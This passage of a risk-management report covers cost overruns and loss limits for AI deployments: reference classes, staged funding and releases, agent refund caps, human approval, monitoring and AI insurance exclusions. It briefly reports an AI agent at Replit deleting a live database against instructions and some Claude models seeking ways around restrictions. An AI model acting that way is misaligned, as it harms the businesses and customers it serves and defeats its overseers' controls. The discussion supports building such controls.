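Capable leadership may make escalation worse. In their uniqueness study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that projects with an effective sponsor, the senior person responsible for securing support, were more likely to have extreme overruns. They suggest that such sponsors protect projects that should have ended. The evidence for this explanation is weak because the sample contained only completed projects, so it could not show which sponsors would have cancelled which projects. Interviewees may also have called a sponsor effective because that sponsor found more money for a troubled project.

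If effective sponsors protect failing projects, someone other than the sponsor should control the spending ceiling. Under one workable rule, funding stops automatically at the ceiling, and people who did not approve the original project decide whether to restart it. The ceiling must be based on the original estimate so that rebaselining cannot raise it. A rule strict enough to stop failing projects will sometimes also stop one that was about to succeed.

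HM Treasury already applies a limited version of this rule when local authorities compete for central funding. The government makes a provisional award based on an outline business case and confirms it only after a full business case has settled the costs. Officials agree a margin of error at the outset, and the government will not support further funding beyond it.

Staged funding releases money only as the team resolves a project's main uncertainties. In the example above, the money wasted on projects that hit the $30 million ceiling averages about $1.9 million per approved project. If an early trial costs $1 million and adds nothing to the finished system, it pays for itself only if it identifies more than about half of those failures. The trial should therefore test whatever is most likely to cause a large overrun. For an insurer's claims system, that may be the connection to the old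 payment software rather than the model's accuracy on a clean set of sample claims.

### Choosing a class for an AI project

There is no public record of estimated and actual costs for AI projects, so a sponsor has to use overrun data from another class of project. Planners of fusion plants have the same problem. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how they use data from other very large projects, usually at percentiles between P50 and P80. It acknowledges doubts about whether risks carry over from one field to another, but calls this approach the only practical way to base corrections to cost estimates on evidence.

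The best guide is the type of work that will use most of the money. For example, connecting a model to an insurer's payment system is mainly an IT integration project, even if the model is the new part. The table lists the main options and the error each could lead to.

| Reference class | When it fits | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| All IT projects | The organisation is building AI into existing systems | Misses problems specific to AI, and the 2022 data end in 2014 |
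| Data management projects | Most of the money goes on preparing and moving data | May overstate the risk for private companies, because the figures cover only public projects |
| The organisation's own IT projects | It has a long record of similar work | Understates the tail, because extreme cases may be missing |
| Highly modular projects | The organisation is repeating one finished installation many times | Understates the risk if each department needs its own changes |
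| Small AI pilots | The new project is another small trial with a fixed price | Greatly understates the cost of full integration |

In their study of 1,355 public projects, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that 41% of data management projects went more than 25% over budget, compared with 18% of all projects. They do not say how many data management projects they studied, so the 41% may be imprecise. In the 2026 study of modular projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that 8.3% of highly modular projects went more than 50% over budget, compared with 18.7% of the others. A sponsor who wrongly treats an AI integration as modular could underestimate this risk by more than half.

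An organisation's own record reflects its staff, suppliers and habits. But under the 2022 curve, if an organisation has finished 50 projects, there is a 52% chance that none of them cost ten times its estimate. The organisation can use its own projects to set a P80 budget and the larger database to estimate the tail.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe how the Swedish government estimated the cost of closing its nuclear power plants, a job with almost no precedents. Consultants had put the risk of an overrun below that of ordinary roads and railways. A senior official thought this made no sense for work that would take much longer and was less familiar, so the government used the road and rail figures as a minimum and planned to revise them as it learned more.

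The class of all IT projects can serve as a similar minimum for AI integration, because AI integration includes most of the usual IT work and adds uncertainty about the model's performance. This argument is weaker than the Swedish one, since AI tools may also make some of the work cheaper. If the estimate already assumes those savings, however, any shortfall in them will appear as an overrun. Choosing too risky a class may also lead the organisation to reject good projects or tie up money it could use elsewhere. Staged funding reduces both risks, since the organisation does not have to commit the full amount at the start.

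None of these classes covers the cost of running an AI system. HM Treasury also has no generic addition for the running costs of IT systems, because Mott MacDonald lacked the data. The Treasury recommends calculating how far those costs could rise before a project stops being worthwhile. If an insurer expects a model to cost $100,000 a year to run and save $1 million, the saving disappears when the running cost reaches ten times the plan, and in the earlier claims example it reached 12 times.

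## Limiting the damage when a deployment fails

A reserve helps an organisation survive a loss but does not make the loss smaller. The worst loss from a system in use is hard to forecast, because the tail exponents in the loss records are uncertain and often close to 1. But an organisation can often limit how much a system can lose before someone has to act. For example, a retailer can limit how much money an AI agent can access, even if it does not know how often the agent will get refunds wrong.

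Some measures, such as testing before launch, make failures rarer, while others, such as spending limits, cap their size. The difference matters most when the tail is heavy. Suppose a system has a 10% chance each year of a failure that costs at least $1 million, and losses above that amount follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1. The yearly chance of losing more than $100 million is then 0.1%. Testing that prevents nine in ten failures lowers this to 0.01%, but the average loss per failure is still infinite under the model. A reliable cap of $20 million rules out any larger loss and reduces the average to about $4 million.

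A cap that fails one time in 100 makes losses beyond it 100 times rarer, but still possible. A second, equally reliable cap makes them 10,000 times rarer than with no cap, but only if the two fail independently. Two caps in the same piece of software may well fail together.

### Modular design and agile delivery

A module is a group of parts that depend heavily on one another but only weakly on other modules, so a fault in one module should do little damage elsewhere. For example, an insurer could let an AI model propose payments while a separate program refuses any payment above the policy's limit. In the simulation of 300 components, a hundredfold overrun spread to 75 dependents and made the project cost 26 times its estimate. If the overrun had spread to only five dependents, the project would have cost about three times its estimate.

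The largest study of modularity, a 2026 paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, covers the cost of building projects, not any harm after completion. They found a tail exponent of 2.63 for the four project types they consider fully modular: solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines. For the other 19 types, including IT, it was 0.97. But they took the four from the top of a table that ranked project types by average overrun, so the modular group was bound to look good. Pipelines make up 437 of the group's 612 projects. Of those pipelines, 9.6% went more than 50% over budget, almost the same as the 10.0% for roads, which they put in the less modular group.

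The evidence for modular IT is weaker still. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared 23 project types and proposed modularity and slower decisions as ways to counter IT's extreme overruns. Budzier and Flyvbjerg had earlier recommended modularity for public IT because longer projects had larger overruns. Neither recommendation is based on a comparison of modular and non-modular IT projects.

*Taxing the Taxpayers* (Roy, Mishra and Sinha, 2022) examined 240 US federal technology programmes, which Roy told Federal News Network contained about 800 projects and 4,000 smaller units of work. Programmes with more projects changed their baselines more often, but this link was weaker where agencies had divided the work more finely or had more competent programme managers. Dividing the work may have helped, or agencies may have divided it finely only when they already understood it well. The study counted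 baseline changes and did not measure the size of overruns.

Agile teams deliver software in small working pieces and revise the plan as they go. In theory this limits losses, because a sponsor who stops early keeps the finished pieces. The data in the 2022 power-law study did not distinguish agile projects from others, so the study could not test this. In their review of past work, Flyvbjerg and colleagues list an earlier comparison of 42 software projects. The median project with a flexible method took 1% more effort than estimated, compared with 38% for projects that followed a fixed sequence. The median delay was 6% in both groups. At the rate in the Oxford data, a sample of 42 would contain only four or five projects that cost more than double their estimates, too few to compare extreme overruns between the two groups.

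The federal evidence on agile methods is contradictory. Roy and colleagues found that agile programmes changed their baselines more often. In INFORMS's *New Research Identifies Best Practices* (2021), Roy suggests that these programmes often plan too little at the start and rely too much on later changes. Agile teams may also openly revise plans that other teams would keep and fail to meet. However, Lisa Schlosser, then the acting federal chief information officer, told Federal News Network that agencies using agile methods had better cost and schedule performance.

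Roy and Schlosser both relied on the government's public IT Dashboard, which may not be accurate enough to settle the question. When GAO reviewed software projects at seven departments, about half reported delivering something usable every six months, but these reports differed significantly from the dashboard's data.

Broader reviews do not provide the missing evidence. *Does agile pay off?* (Stehlík, 2024) summarises a meta-analysis of 41 studies that found benefits for people's attitudes, behaviour and thinking but did not examine cost overruns. Hanslo and Tanner (2027) reviewed 53 studies of agile projects and found that researchers measured success inconsistently and disagreed about its causes. Small deliveries are still a sensible way to give a sponsor chances to stop a project, but there is no good evidence that they make the tail of IT costs thinner.

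Modular design also costs money, because developers have to define and test the connections between modules. It fails when modules share something the designers overlooked, such as a login service or an AI model. It also does not help to divide the work into many small projects and then launch the system for everyone at once, as the SAAQ did with its licensing system.

### Releasing gradually and keeping a way back

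In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new system first. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to a random 1% of the computers it eventually crashed and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

The cost of staging a release depends on how quickly faults appear. A release that starts with 1% of users and doubles every week takes seven weeks to reach everyone and gives up about 5.7 weeks of full benefit. For a system that saves $10 million a year, that is about $1.1 million. If faults appear within hours and the release can double every day, the cost is only about $160,000. Staging a security update also leaves customers open to attack while they wait for it.

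Staging works best against common faults that appear quickly. If 1,000 of 100,000 customers try a system first, a fault that harms one customer in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the trial. A slow fault, such as Zillow's overpayment for homes, can go unnoticed even in a large trial.

If the fault appears after full release, the organisation needs an old system or manual process to fall back on. Most Veterans Affairs hospitals had one, but Canada's pay staff did not. Keeping a fallback means paying for it as well as the new system, and it may not be able to handle the full workload. If an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and keeps enough clerks to process 200, a ten-day failure leaves 8,000 claims waiting, though the clerks can still pay the most urgent ones.

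A manual process is more likely to work if people use it regularly. An insurer could always send a random tenth of its claims to clerks. This would keep their skills current and give the insurer independent decisions to compare with the model's. Robodebt had no such comparison, because one program applied the same rule to every case.

Rolling back to an earlier version costs less than running two systems, but it needs testing. Knight Capital's staff increased its losses by going back to the old code, and although CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its file, that did not help computers that could no longer restart. The only convincing test is to roll back or restore a backup on a realistic copy of the system.

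Backups protect only data, and only up to the time of the last copy. They cannot recall an email or recover money that a customer has already spent. If an AI agent has permission to delete the backups as well as the live data, one mistake can destroy both.

### Limits on what an AI agent can do

An AI agent may ignore its instructions, as Replit's did when it deleted a live database. A retailer whose agent issues refunds should therefore set refund limits in its payment system, where the agent cannot change them.

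Suppose a retailer's agent can refund up to 100,000 customers, at up to $500 each, before staff make their daily check. A second version can refund at most 500 customers before the check, with a total limit of $100 per customer. The retailer normally receives 400 refund requests a day, 20 of them for more than $100.

| | Broad permission | Narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| Customers refunded before the daily check | Up to 100,000 | Up to 500 |
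| Most that one customer can receive | $500 | $100 |
| Largest loss before the check | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Normal day with 400 requests | All paid at once | 380 paid at once, 20 wait for staff |
| 100,000 requests of under $100 after a cancelled product | One day | 200 days |

The narrow permission makes the largest loss 1,000 times smaller. If each of the 20 larger requests each day takes ten minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, the permission costs $200 a day, or $73,000 a year. Even ignoring smaller losses, that is worth paying if the yearly chance of the $50 million loss it prevents is more than about one in 700.

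The delays occur mainly on unusual days. After the product cancellation, the last customers would wait more than six months for their money. Staff could instead check each batch of 500 for ten minutes and then release the next one. Checking all 200 batches would take about 33 hours of work, which five people could finish in a day. But every faulty batch they approved could add another $50,000 to the loss.

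The retailer can still lose more than the $50,000 limit. If it runs 20 copies of the agent and gives each its own limit, the largest loss is $1 million. If the daily check misses the error for 30 days, even a single agent can lose $1.5 million. The limit must also apply to each customer's total, or the agent could pay the same person $100 many times.

A cap on payments would not stop the agent from refusing thousands of valid refunds or sending customers false information. Each of these actions needs its own limit, such as a maximum number of refusals or messages before a person reviews a sample. Agents may also look for ways around a restriction, as Anthropic found with some Claude models, so the retailer should try to bypass its own limits before relying on them.

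### Human approval and monitoring

Human approval is best suited to actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records or sending large payments. It can prevent a loss completely if the reviewer recognises the mistake, but it fails when the reviewer has too many requests or too little information. If a proper review takes three minutes, 200 requests take ten hours, so a reviewer who must finish them in an eight-hour day has to hurry. Reviewers also tend to approve requests out of habit when nearly all of them are harmless.

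Many of Michigan's unemployment fraud findings were wrong even though staff had apparently played some part in them, which suggests that human involvement alone is not enough to prevent errors. Reviewers are more useful if they get few requests, can refuse them without penalty, and see the exact action instead of the agent's summary of it.

An organisation can check whether approval still works by planting harmful test requests among the real ones. The test has to be fairly large to be precise. If a reviewer catches all of 20 planted requests, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

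Monitoring can reduce the number of mistakes after the first. The retailer's system could stop all refunds automatically when the hourly total is unusually high. An automatic stop does not depend on a manager's willingness to act, which was missing in Robodebt. But false alarms interrupt good work. An alarm with a 1% chance of going off wrongly in any hour would stop a system that runs around the clock about 88 times a year. Staff who deal with that many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the alarm off.

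Alarms for large totals also miss small, steady errors. An agent that overpays 400 customers a day by $2 each would lose $292,000 a year without any hour's total looking unusual. Checking 20 random refunds a day would expose this error on the first day, provided the checker works out the correct amount independently. *Theorizing outliers* found a link between monitoring and extreme results, but that finding concerns projects under construction, not systems in use.

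### Passing the loss to suppliers and insurers

An organisation can also make someone else pay for part of a loss. A contract may hold the supplier of an AI system responsible for its faults, but suppliers often cap their liability, for example at one year's fees. Under that cap, an insurer that pays its supplier $2 million a year would recover at most $2 million of a $60 million loss and bear the other $58 million itself. It might not recover even the $2 million if the same fault affected 1,000 customers who were each owed that amount, because the supplier would then owe $2 billion and might go bankrupt.

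Insurance has a similar weakness, because the retailer still bears any loss above the policy limit. A policy with a $10 million limit and a $1 million deductible, the part the retailer pays first, would cover only $10 million of the retailer's possible $50 million loss.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In late 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American were asking US regulators for permission to do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims would probably increase.

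In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance. Businesses buy this insurance mainly to cover claims for injury and property damage. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage under the separate part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

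The main reason insurers give is that one error can produce many claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on.

Insurers have reason to worry about claims that share a cause. An insurer with 10,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, should expect to pay an average of about $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. But if they all come from one shared model with a 1% yearly chance of a serious fault, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century.

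It is less clear how much cover companies have lost. Jergler quotes Alana McMullin, a lawyer who has seen more insurers file to use the exclusions but said nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies did not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes. By November, exclusions had also spread to professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

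The wording of the standard exclusions may cause disputes. They define generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. A chatbot clearly fits, but a vision system that only accepts or rejects products may not, even though Lyons uses one to explain insurers' concern. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, argues that several existing policies may still cover AI losses. Cyber or property insurance, for example, might pay for lost business after a logistics platform fails. General liability insurance probably would not have covered the retailer's mistaken refunds even before the exclusions, because they involve no injury or property damage.

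Separate policies for AI could replace some of the lost cover. Lyons notes that insurers excluded computer attacks from ordinary policies about twenty years ago and then built a large market in cyber insurance. But most companies have not bought an AI policy, according to Erin Kenneally, who was interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally's company sells evidence that insurers can use to price AI risks, so she benefits if they offer more of this cover.

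Better loss data would help insurers set prices, but the first records are not very relevant to companies that deploy AI. These companies barely appear in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits described in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026). They may have had few large losses so far, or they may have settled them privately. Until insurers can tell which, an organisation should not count on insurance to cover its worst case.

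### What heavy precautions cost

Precautions delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. Budzier and Flyvbjerg quote the software writer Tom DeMarco, who argued in 1995 that finishing on time and on budget "never should have been the supreme goal". DeMarco thought creating software that transforms a company mattered more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite research in which people avoided choices with variable results even when those choices did better in the long run.

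This objection is strongest if the gains from AI are also heavy-tailed. Suppose 19 of 20 proposed systems would each save $200,000 a year and the other would save $20 million. If a strict approval process rejects a quarter of proposals regardless of their value, the company loses about $6 million a year in savings on average, $5 million of it from the one-in-four chance of rejecting the best system. McKinsey's finding that about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI is consistent with heavy-tailed gains, but it relies on managers' estimates and does not measure gains from individual projects.

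Even a short delay for testing can cost more than it saves. If a system would save $10 million a year, three more months of testing costs $2.5 million in lost savings. If the testing removes a 1% chance of a $60 million loss, it is worth only $600,000 on average. It would be worth $3 million if the chance were 5%, but an organisation can rarely tell 1% from 5% before launch. If the loss could bankrupt the organisation, it may also reasonably pay more for testing than the testing saves on average.

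These figures count more against rejecting systems or delaying them for months than against starting with tight limits. The retailer's refund agent can begin work immediately under the narrow permission, and the retailer can raise the limit as evidence accumulates. But a tight limit would remove much of the value of systems that need scale, such as a fraud detector that compares transactions across all customers.

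The retailer also needs to decide what evidence would justify a higher limit. If staff check 10,000 random refunds and find no serious errors, the true error rate is probably below three in 10,000. That is good evidence about ordinary mistakes but weak evidence about the chance that a faulty update makes every refund wrong, so it can justify raising the limit but not removing it.
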